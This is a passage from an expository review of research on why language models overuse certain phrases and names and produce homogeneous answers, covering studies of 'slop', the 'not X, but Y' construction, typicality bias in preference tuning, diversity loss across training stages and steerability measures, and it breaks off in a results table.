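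The small ratios may affect how the prose reads more than the large ones do. If a person writes one participial clause in every 200 words, a model that uses them at four times that rate writes ten in a 500-word page. If people use a word once in ten million words, a model that uses it at 100 times that rate still writes it only once in 100,000.

The journal version, *Do LLMs write like humans?* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), reports that the differences persist in larger models and are bigger in instruction-tuned models than in base models. Reinhart's notes page, *LLM style*, describes the models' writing as denser and more academic than people's, even when the prompt came from fiction or a television script. Nominalisations are more noticeable in a quarrel between two characters than in a research abstract. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Is it human or is it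 AI?*, Reinhart says that people change how they write to suit the occasion, and that models do not necessarily do so.

Human writing varies too, so a gap between model and human text means little without knowing how large that variation normally is. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) therefore scales each gap by the differences between consecutive passages of human text. If consecutive pages of human prose typically differ by 5 points on a scale of formality, a 5-point difference in a model's page is normal, but a 20-point difference is unusual. The method can also detect text that varies much less than a person's, which is also a poor imitation.

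### Slop in the wider sense

Paech and colleagues use "slop" for over-represented wording, but many people use it for bad machine-written text of any kind. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define the word. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven mentioned repetition, seven mentioned factual errors, and only two mentioned template-like sentences. The researchers sorted the answers into seven faults: low density of information, irrelevance, factual error, bias, poor structure, incoherence and the wrong tone.

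Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries, said whether each text was slop, and highlighted the faults. They largely agreed on where the faults were, with 64% to 80% of the highlighted passages overlapping for each pair of editors. But they hardly agreed on which texts were slop. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was between −0.12 and 0.11. Kappa can look too low when a label is uncommon, and the editors called only about a third of the texts slop, but a measure that adjusts for this was still only 0.07 to 0.21.

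The faults associated with the label also varied by type of text. In news articles they included irrelevance, incoherence and the wrong tone, while in short answers factual errors and poor structure had the strongest association. Automated labelling worked poorly. GPT-5, given the same guide as the editors, labelled 8% of texts as slop, compared with 34% for people, and its agreement with them was no better than chance. A simple statistical model did best when it used only features of sentence structure, but it still ranked a slop text above an acceptable one only about two times in three.

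A program can count the phrases that a model overuses, but these are only part of what annoys readers, since human writing can also read as slop and some machine writing does not. A model could avoid every one of these phrases and still pad an article with a passage about the surgeons of Roman gladiators, which all three editors marked as irrelevant.

### "Not X, but Y"

Clichéd uses of "not X, but Y" are hard to count because a program that searches for the wording also finds legitimate ones. "The meeting is not on Tuesday but on Wednesday" corrects a mistake somebody might have made. "We do not sell products. We build experiences." denies something only to make the next sentence sound grander. Rhetoricians call this kind of self-correction epanorthosis, and Cicero used it.

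Paech and colleagues found the construction up to 6.3 times as common in some models' text as in human writing. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) tested whether the excess depends on genre. Three sizes of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) wrote short texts from prompts that never mentioned rhetoric. Boggia cut these and a set of human texts into passages of a few hundred words, and a program counted how often the construction appeared per 10,000 words, including versions split over two sentences.

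| Genre | People | Models | Models ÷ people | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal answers to questions | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

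The fourth column shows over-representation, which is the models' rate divided by the human rate, for each genre. In oratory it is 33.5 ÷ 14.9, or about 2.2, so the models used the construction more than twice as often as human speakers. In informal answers it is 1.3 ÷ 8.2, or 0.16, about a sixth of the human rate. Mixing the two genres in equal amounts would give a ratio of 1.5, which is inaccurate for both. Boggia concludes that a good model should match the human rate in each genre, and that removing the construction altogether would be a mistake.

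The study is a pilot, and its small samples make the numbers uncertain. It used 17 passages of the models' oratory and 21 of their informal answers. If a passage has about 300 words, the figure of 33.5 comes from about 17 instances and the figure of 1.3 from only one. The p-value in the last column is the probability of a gap at least that large if models and people did not differ. With seven genres, there is about a 30% chance that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 by luck. A strict correction for this would require a value below 0.007, and neither of the two notable results comes close, as Boggia acknowledges.

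The detector is a bigger problem, because its errors can change the results a lot. Boggia checked an Italian version of it against passages that two people had labelled by hand. In model text, 82% of the cases it flagged were real self-corrections, but in human text only 17% were, because people mostly used the same words for ordinary contrasts. If the English version made errors at the same rates, the true rates in oratory would be about 27 for models and 2.5 for people, and the ratio would rise from 2.2 to about 11. In informal answers, the rates would be 1.1 for models and 1.4 for people, so most of the gap would disappear. This correction is rough, since the Italian version also missed nearly half of the real cases.

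The comparison has other limits. The human speeches are by Lincoln, Jefferson, Theodore Roosevelt and others of their time, and oratory has changed since then. All three models come from one company, and their rates still differ. In oratory, Haiku used the construction as often as the human speakers did, while Opus used it three times as often. The fiction result is the opposite of what Paech and colleagues found using different models, human texts and search patterns. Some models probably overuse the construction in some genres, but nobody has yet established a general rate.

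### Measuring how alike answers are

Homogeneity requires a number for how similar two answers are. Most studies get it from an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. If A and B are the lists for two answers, their cosine similarity is

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

A · B is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and |A| is the length of A drawn as an arrow. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 because their arrows point in nearly the same direction. The similarity of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0 because their arrows are at right angles. The similarity measures how closely the arrows' directions match, and researchers still have to show what a given value means for readers.

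In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to more than 70 models. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as a request for a motto or a two-sentence birthday message, and collected 50 answers to each. They set the temperature at 1 and top-p at 0.9, which allows a good deal of randomness. For 79% of the pairings of a model with a request, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8.

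Different models' outputs also resembled one another, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a set of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "sleek, without compromising". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced an identical motto for a page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Some requests have few good answers, but this seems to explain little of the similarity among responses. Jiang and colleagues asked people how many reasonable answers requests had, and about 19% of the ratings were below three. Average similarity was 0.80 for requests that at least one rater thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.84 for the rest.

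### The comparison group

A similarity of 0.8 means little without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to different requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that almost any sensible pair of answers to the same question would score higher than this. Two answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" share a topic, vocabulary and format even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief, while an answer about doubling the oxygen in the air and a blurb for an invented religion share none of these.

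Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of this second kind, which answer the same request with different ideas. They used answers shared by Jiang and colleagues. To identify different ideas, they had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of each answer for 15 of the requests. They also used a program to cluster the answers by their embeddings for all 50 requests.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
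|---|---|---|
| To different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| To the same request, with different ideas according to Claude | 0.70 | 20% |
| To the same request, with different ideas according to the clustering program | 0.72 | 32% |
| To the same request, with any ideas | Not given | 61% |

The 61% in the last row comes from a test in which Jiang and colleagues used min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. Their ordinary settings gave a figure at least as high. The 61% is comparable with the 20% and 32% because all three count single pairs, whereas the 79% counts averages over 50 answers. Answers to the same request passed 0.8 between 1.9 and 3.1 times as often as answers with clearly different ideas. This stricter comparison still shows some sameness, but much less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

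Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge a weakness even in this stricter comparison. Language models wrote both answers in every pair, so any style that models share also raises the similarity of pairs with different ideas. If models do share a style, the comparison understates how similar their answers are.

### Time as a river

In the best-known result from *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 metaphors for time from 25 models on a two-dimensional chart and reported that they formed just two groups, around "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Such a chart can place answers close together even when their embeddings are far apart. In similar charts that Schaeffer and colleagues made for twelve topics, the two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation among the answers. Three clustering methods that used many more dimensions all found more than two groups.

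Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new answers from 15 models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The percentages total more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. Among 2,150 of the original team's answers, 90.2% compared time to a river and 3.3% to weaving.

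The critics are right that there were not two groups, but their results are closer to one group with scattered exceptions. Many of the exceptions are answers that offered several metaphors, mostly from five of the models. Among the 617 answers that settled on a single metaphor, 85.1% chose the river, and the variety was lower than two equally common metaphors would give. These results do little to ease worries about sameness. The choice of topic is a better reason for caution. Of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, including love, food and the internet, time produced the least variety within each model.

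The sameness has also persisted. The 15 models included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both released after the original study, and answers from the same model still had an average similarity of 0.805.

Models that share an idea can still word it differently. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews by six models formed separate clusters by style. In a study by Reinhart and colleagues, a program identified whether a human or one of the study's six models had written a passage 66% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing. Texts can also become more alike in style without becoming more alike in meaning, as in the analysis of more than 880,000 texts described in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

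Jiang and colleagues argued that models were hard to tell apart. For each request, they took the 50 most similar answers from a pool of 1,250 and found that about eight different models had written them, on average. If every model wrote answers unlike any other model's, all 50 would come from one model. But if it made no difference which model wrote an answer, the 50 would come from about 22 models, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. The models' answers therefore overlap but still differ somewhat from one model to another.

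### The missing human answers

Neither team compared the models with people who had answered the same requests. This matters for the river because people have used it as a metaphor for time since Heraclitus. If 80% of people would also choose it, its over-representation is about 1, so the models are homogeneous but the river is not one of their clichés. If only 20% would, its over-representation is about 4, so the models are homogeneous and the river is one of their clichés. The published evidence doesn't show which is true.

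Collecting human answers has become difficult. In a small pilot, Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers to three requests from paid online participants, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use them as a baseline. Answers written before chatbots became common would avoid this problem, if enough exist for comparable requests.

### Who could restore variety

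The two teams also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues concluded that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level", which only developers could provide. They did not want variety to depend on users choosing the right settings, and when they tested min-p, 61% of pairs still passed 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method does not rule out other remedies outside training, and that Jiang's team did not test any change to training either. They add that min-p's failure is unsurprising, because the human ratings collected by its own creators show no gain in variety. In their own tests, simple rewordings of the request increased the measured variety.

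## Why models overuse phrases that people seldom write

Models may overuse clichés such as "one of the most" because they are common in the text the models learned from. This does not explain why models so often use the name Elara, which people seldom use. Most of the evidence points to post-training as the cause, though researchers disagree about which part of it is responsible.

### The lighthouse stories

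In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tested the simple explanation by comparing models' stories with text the models could have learned from. They gave each of four models five story prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small reasoning version of Olmo 3, the family with published training data.

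Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, seven occupations such as "keeper" and "clockmaker", and "lighthouse". A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Hamilton and Mimno then counted the same words in 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021 and in the part of Olmo 3's training data that a classifier labeled as fiction. The table gives some of the rates per million words.

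| Word | Models' stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining text | Fiction in post-training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| baker | 161 | 20 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

"Elias" appeared about 900 times as often in the models' stories as in the novels. The name was similarly rare in amateur stories from Reddit, so the models were not imitating amateurs either.

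Olmo 3's post-training text is closer to its stories in how often it uses these phrases, especially "Elara", which is 90 times as common in the post-training text as in the pretraining fiction. Other models wrote most of Olmo 3's example answers, so much of its overuse of the name probably comes from them. The name is still far less common in the post-training text than in Olmo 3's stories.

The first column of the table combines four models whose word choices differ widely. Most uses of "Elias" came from Gemini, most uses of "Mara" from GPT and most uses of "Elara" from Olmo 3. Since the training data is Olmo 3's alone, it is fairer to compare it with only that model's stories. In these, "Elias" is 17 times as common as in the post-training fiction, "Elara" 61 times and "lighthouse" 194 times. The gap for "Elias" is much smaller than when all four models are combined.

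The names that models give to invented experts also vary by company. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in up to 93% of its answers, while Claude's usual choice was Elena Vasquez, which appeared in 66% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers and 10% of those from the later Claude Opus 4.7. Each figure rests on only 30 prompts, but differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. If the names reflected how often they appear on the web, companies that train on much the same web would presumably end up with similar names. Other writers have traced "Thorne" to a collection of science-fiction book descriptions and "Elara Voss" to video game characters, or have pointed to the sound of the names. These accounts may explain where a name came from, but they do not easily explain why it became common in one family of models and not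 in another.

In Olmo 3's post-training data, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of the 11 words. Hamilton and Mimno also give the figures by stage, but these add up to 3,010.

| Stage | Stories | Stories with any of the 11 words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

The words were most common in some of the smaller datasets. They appeared in 20.4% of 1,650 stories in one set of instruction-following examples, but in 2.6% of the stories derived from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

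The rising shares suggest, but do not prove, that the later stages favour lighthouse stories. DPO trains a model on the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer, and Hamilton and Mimno counted lighthouses only in the preferred ones. If the rejected answers mentioned lighthouses just as often, DPO would probably have done little to make them more likely.

Hamilton and Mimno don't settle on a cause. They speculate that post-training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which are both plentiful in the training stories, and that the models use harmless material instead. This could explain why a model writes about a lighthouse keeper rather than a video game character, but not why it calls the keeper Elias, since thousands of other names are equally harmless.

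The vagueness of the request may also explain part of the gap. "Write a story" leaves every choice to the model, including the characters, which someone asking for fan fiction has already chosen. The most informative comparison would therefore be with training stories written in response to equally vague requests, and lighthouses might be much more common in those. Hamilton and Mimno mention similar behaviour with more complex prompts but give no figures.

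### How a taste for familiar text narrows the answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer a mechanism that could turn a small tendency into a large one. They start from a finding in psychology that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge easily understood text as truer and better. If raters share this typicality bias, an answer earns extra reward just for being familiar. The full paper, which also proposes a way of prompting for more variety, writes the reward for answer y to prompt x as

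r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the real quality of the answer, and π_ref is the probability the model assigned to the answer before preference tuning, used as a measure of how typical the answer is. The number α sets the size of the bonus for typicality, and ε is noise that is the same for every answer to a prompt.

Preference tuning multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β), where β is again the strength of the penalty. The bonus contributes exp(α log π_ref / β) to this product, which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. The noise term cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%. The result is

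π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

If α is above zero, the original probabilities are raised to a power above 1. A bigger bonus or a weaker penalty increases that power.

Suppose a model produces three equally good jokes about coffee with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α equals β, the power is 2. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives new probabilities of 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%. With a power of 5 they would be 91.9%, 7.1% and 0.9%, and most users would hear the same joke, even though the raters found it no funnier than the others. When answers differ in quality, the second factor in the formula can outweigh the bonus, so the effect should be strongest for open-ended requests with many good answers.

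The formula has the same form as lowering the temperature, except that it applies to whole answers and training builds it into the weights. It keeps equally good answers in their original order of likelihood, so it can easily explain why models nearly always compare time to a river if that was already the most likely comparison. It can explain their overuse of the name Elara only if that name was already slightly more likely than the alternatives.

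A name could become a model's default without ever having been common in human text. Suppose a pretrained model chooses a heroine's name from 49 candidates, giving one of them a probability of 4% and each of the others 2%. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to total 100% raises the favourite to only 7.7%, but using the fifth power instead raises it to 40%. Hamilton and Mimno did not sample Olmo 3's base model, so their study cannot show whether that model already gave Elara a slightly higher probability than other names.

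### Whether raters have this taste

*Verbalized Sampling* tested for typicality bias with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. It compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings, using two large base models to measure how probable each answer was. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimated strength of this bias, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. When one answer was more probable by one standard deviation, its odds of being rated more helpful were 42% to 47% higher.

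They also took 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and checked whether five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The models did so in 51.6% to 61.7% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4 made the judgements in one of the datasets, so the pattern is not confined to human raters.

Even when two answers are equally correct, the more predictable one may also be clearer or better organised, and a rater who rewarded clarity would produce a positive α without caring about familiarity. The result shows that raters favour typical text, but it is weaker evidence that they favour it because it is typical.

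The size of the effect is even less certain. The researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, their estimate of 0.57 becomes 0.57/200, or about 0.003, in the formula. If β is 0.1, the power is then about 1.03. A power of 1.03 could still matter, because the probabilities of whole answers differ enormously, but the estimate does not support a power as high as 2 for answers of that length.

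Assistants are usually trained on scores from a reward model rather than directly on raters' judgments, and those scores can favour features that the raters did not. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used pairs of answers that isolated particular features of style, and found that preference models' choices differed from those of the majority of people in 39.4% of evaluations. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models may also favour the recognisable styles of the models that wrote their training data. Such a reward model would give high scores to phrases that earlier models had made into clichés.

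Models may overuse some clichés because they make sentences longer. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) compared sentences with and without a clause beginning "rather than". All four reward models scored the longer version higher, but adding a different clause of the same length produced most of the same gain. A model trained on such scores might learn to write "rather than" largely because it is an easy way to add words.

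### The case of "delve"

"Delve" became the best-known sign of machine-written prose in 2024, and Juzek and Ward have tried to explain its overuse in two studies. In the first, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024), they identified 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscores", that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than people did in scientific abstracts. All 21 had also recently become more common in published abstracts for no obvious reason. They then considered why a model would favour these words.

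| Possible cause | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Rates in scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia | Far below ChatGPT's rates |
| A variety of English used by raters or in the training text | Rates in a collection of national varieties | No variety used the words especially often |
| Fine-tuning examples | No direct test, as the examples are secret | Open |
| Architecture and algorithms | Llama 2 before and after post-training | Probably not the main cause |
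| Association with scientific writing | No test | Open |
| Human feedback | The same Llama 2 comparison and an experiment with raters | Possible, but inconclusive |

The second row covers a popular theory that models picked up "delve" from Nigerian English through raters in Africa. Juzek and Ward found no support for it, though their samples of most varieties of English held only about a million words each. Despite these negative results, they suspect that training data and model design play some part.

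The Llama 2 comparison measured how unpredictable abstracts were to each version of the model. The base model scored human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewritten ones almost equally, at 1.62 and 1.63. The chat version scored the human abstracts at 1.05 and the rewritten ones at 0.89, which means ChatGPT's prose was noticeably more predictable to it. Because the two versions have the same architecture, this suggests that the difference comes from post-training. But the scores cover whole abstracts, not just the 21 words, and they can't separate the effects of fine-tuning and human feedback, because the chat version had been through both.

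In the experiment, people in India chose between abstracts with and without the overused words. They had no clear preference overall but disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because the word was already notorious.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Llama 3.2, one from before post-training and one from after, continue the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The post-trained version used 814 words significantly more than the base version, and it used 813 of these significantly more than the human authors had. Both versions had the same pretraining, so this is strong evidence that post-training causes the overuse in this model.

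The role of human feedback is less clear. Juzek and Ward assume that feedback is responsible, because nobody had shown that fine-tuning on examples inflates particular words. To test this, they recruited 400 people from countries such as Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines, where companies often hire raters, and asked them to choose between abstracts of similar length and content. Participants chose the version with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time.

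Even a 52.4% preference could have a large effect. In a reward model, it corresponds to a lead of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096 points. If β is 0.1, preference tuning multiplies the odds of the favoured version by exp(0.096/0.1), or about 2.6.

But the preference itself may be due to chance. The main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs from the same set of 30. A second analysis accounts for this and also puts the average preference at 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. The paper reports this as highly significant, but the test compares it with zero rather than with 50%, which would be an even split. The average is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance more than one time in ten.

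Juzek and Ward do not claim to know why raters would favour these words. Young raters might prefer words that were already becoming fashionable, or hurried raters might treat an impressive word as a sign of quality because it is quicker to spot than a good argument.

Boggia suggests that if preference tuning can make models overuse a word, it could also make them overuse the "not X, but Y" construction, but acknowledges that this is an inference. *Not X, but When* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. The study measured the Mandarin version of the construction in 12 small open models at different stages of training, including two that had been through DPO. Ten of the 12 used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 for people and 2.4 to 8.7 for commercial models. Fine-tuning and DPO therefore don't automatically produce this cliché. Something in how companies train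 commercial models seems to matter, but outsiders can't inspect that training.

### Where in training the variety falls

Because the Allen Institute for AI publishes Olmo 3 at every stage, researchers can see when its answers become alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three lines of post-training from the same base model:

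- Think, the reasoning line, starts with fine-tuning on answers from two other models, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
- Instruct takes the fine-tuned Think model, trains it on about 2.2 million more examples from a wider range of sources, and then goes through the same two later stages.
- RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, from mathematics to story writing, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety.

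| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The variety of Think's output fell by 62% during fine-tuning and hardly changed overall after that. Instruct started from that fine-tuned model. Training on broader examples restored some variety, but DPO then removed much of it. The two lines therefore lost variety at different stages, although they used the same sequence of methods. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data, though they did not vary the data alone. Instruct's extra round of training may explain part of the difference.

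These results are hard to reconcile with typicality bias as the main cause of sameness in Olmo 3, because Think had lost 62% of its variety before any preference tuning. The bias could still have entered indirectly, since the two models that wrote Think's training examples had been through post-training, and a model that learns from narrow answers will also produce them. Zhang and colleagues also accept that fine-tuning can reduce variety before preference tuning begins.

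*The One-Word Census* (2026) also points to fine-tuning. It covers 105 models, and for a few open ones it measured how closely their one-word answers matched the other models' answers at each stage of training. With Olmo 3.1 32B, a larger relative of the models above, the share of answers that matched the most common choice rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after fine-tuning. DPO and reinforcement learning changed this share little. Part of the rise may be because a base model has not yet learned to answer questions.

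In that study, the word "serendipity" followed a pattern much like Elara's. The base model never chose it in 199 valid answers to the prompt "Pick a word". Fine-tuning introduced it, even though it is rare in the post-training data. It then fell to 7% of answers after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

A model can also lose variety in its ideas while its wording becomes more varied. Karouzos and colleagues found that, on story prompts, 16 answers from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 different stories, while 16 from Think or Instruct contained about 2.6. Yet Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Removing stock phrases from such a model's stories would change the wording but leave the plots much the same.

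Think's and Instruct's stories were less varied than the base model's, but they were also better. A language model acting as judge preferred them more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero's stories kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but the judge preferred them to the base model's only about half the time. Some loss of variety is desirable on tasks with right and wrong answers. A model that stops making varied mistakes gives less varied answers, but that doesn't justify writing 16 stories with nearly the same plot.

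### When fine-tuning restores variety

Fine-tuning does not have to reduce the variety of a model's answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For the three coffee jokes, this chance is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%. After typicality bias with a power of 2, it is 50%. The ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by that of the people it should resemble. A ratio above 1 means too little variety, which researchers call mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means too much. If people told the jokes in the original proportions, R would be 0.50/0.38, about 1.3.

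The researchers trained four small open models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this training, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so they gave the same answer much more often than people did. With more than about 3,000 human answers, all four models came within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. A little training could raise the ratio, however. One model that started close to the human level rose to 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

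The researchers then repeated the experiment with people's solutions to programming problems, measuring similarity between programs because exact matches were too rare. Two of the models started with too little variety and two with too much, and fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this. If p is the distribution of human answers and q the model's, then

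|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

where C is the collision probability and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. If the divergence is 0.01, for example, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. Fine-tuning reduces this divergence, so with enough data the model's variety must approach that of its examples.

This helps to explain the results for Olmo 3. Fine-tuning brought the models in Skobelev and colleagues' experiments closer to human variety because people had written the examples, while Think learned from the answers of just two models. However, the experiments didn't ask for stories, which are much more complex than survey answers and short programs. The lighthouses are also still hard to explain, because the 11 words appear in only 3.0% of the stories in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. If Olmo 3 had simply matched the overall variety of those examples,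 it would seldom write about lighthouses.

### What models absorb and what training adds

Models learn clichés from human text. Even the name Elara turns up occasionally in amateur stories. Post-training then makes models use some of these clichés more often than people do. The best evidence is a comparison of Llama 3.2 before and after post-training, which shows the same model starting to overuse certain words.

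The evidence is much weaker on why models overuse particular words. Raters' taste for familiar text probably contributes, but fine-tuning can make a model's writing less varied before any rater is involved, and none of the studies explains why Olmo 3 uses Elara more than other rare names. The source of these habits is also changing. A model trained on other models' answers can learn clichés that were never common among people, and a name that one model happened to use often can enter the next model's training data.

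## What users can change by asking

A user who is tired of the name Elara can tell the model to call the heroine of a story Margaret. It is harder to make a letter more formal without making it longer, or to get a hundred stories whose names vary. Since 2025, several experiments have measured how close written instructions come to achieving goals like these.

### Steerability as a distance

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures steerability by placing texts on several scales from 0 to 1, such as reading difficulty and length. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the position the user wanted and the position of the model's text.

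Suppose a user has a short, simple text and asks for a version that is much harder to read but no longer.

| | Reading difficulty | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Text the user wants | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Text the model writes | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The steering error is

√( (0.8 − 0.5)² + (0.4 − 0.8)² ) = √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5

This figure combines two faults. The user asked for an increase of 0.6 in difficulty and got 0.3. Chang and colleagues call such an excess or shortfall miscalibration and divide it by the requested change, which gives 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. The text also became longer by 0.4, a side effect. They divide side effects by the total distance the text moved, here √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the side-effect score is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. This score is 0 if the text changed only in the way the user asked and 1 if none of the change was in that direction.

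A request can also involve several scales at once, such as "harder to read and a little longer". Miscalibration is then the error along the straight line from the original text's position on those scales to the requested position, and side effects are the error at right angles to that line.

The researchers took 64 texts from news reports, Reddit posts, novels and plot summaries and set 32 goals for each, making 2,048 requests. They measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each request asked for changes to three of these, in words such as "slightly more formal", and the fourth was supposed to stay the same. Fixed formulas scored the results, so the scores didn't depend on a judge's taste.

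Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model tested in Meta's Llama 3 series, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for positions chosen at random. Larger models were better than smaller ones at making changes the right size. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 0.455 for the 70-billion version. Side effects hardly improved with size. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median in its family, 0.718, which is still not far from the 0.8 in the example. OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek and Qwen showed the same pattern.

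Some of these side effects follow associations in ordinary writing. When asked only for harder text, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make the text more formal too. Difficulty and formality often occur together, but an angry forum post full of engineering terms can be difficult and informal. The model's median error was 0.404 for requests to move the two qualities in the same direction and 0.535 for requests to move them in opposite directions. A user who wants an unusual combination therefore has less control than one who wants a common one.

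### Better prompts, more attempts and more training

Chang and colleagues then tried three remedies on the small Llama 3.1 model. The first was better prompting. They told the model which features of the text to alter, asked it to explain its edits, or told it to change nothing else. Miscalibration fell most, from a median of 0.667 to 0.444, when they gave specific instructions but didn't tell the model to change nothing else. Side effects stayed large however they worded the request.

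They also generated several rewrites of each text and kept the one with the smallest error, a method known as best-of-N sampling. With only four attempts, the small model's median error fell to 0.404, lower than any model's error with one attempt, including GPT-4.1's 0.429. Each further doubling of the number of attempts, up to 128, lowered the error by at most 0.031. The small model could evidently write better versions but rarely did. An ordinary user would find it hard to copy this method, because the program chose the best rewrite by comparing each one with an exact numerical target.

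Reinforcement learning worked best, though on an easier task, where the request was to change only one of two scales, difficulty or formality. The reward rose as the steering error fell. The table gives average scores.

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
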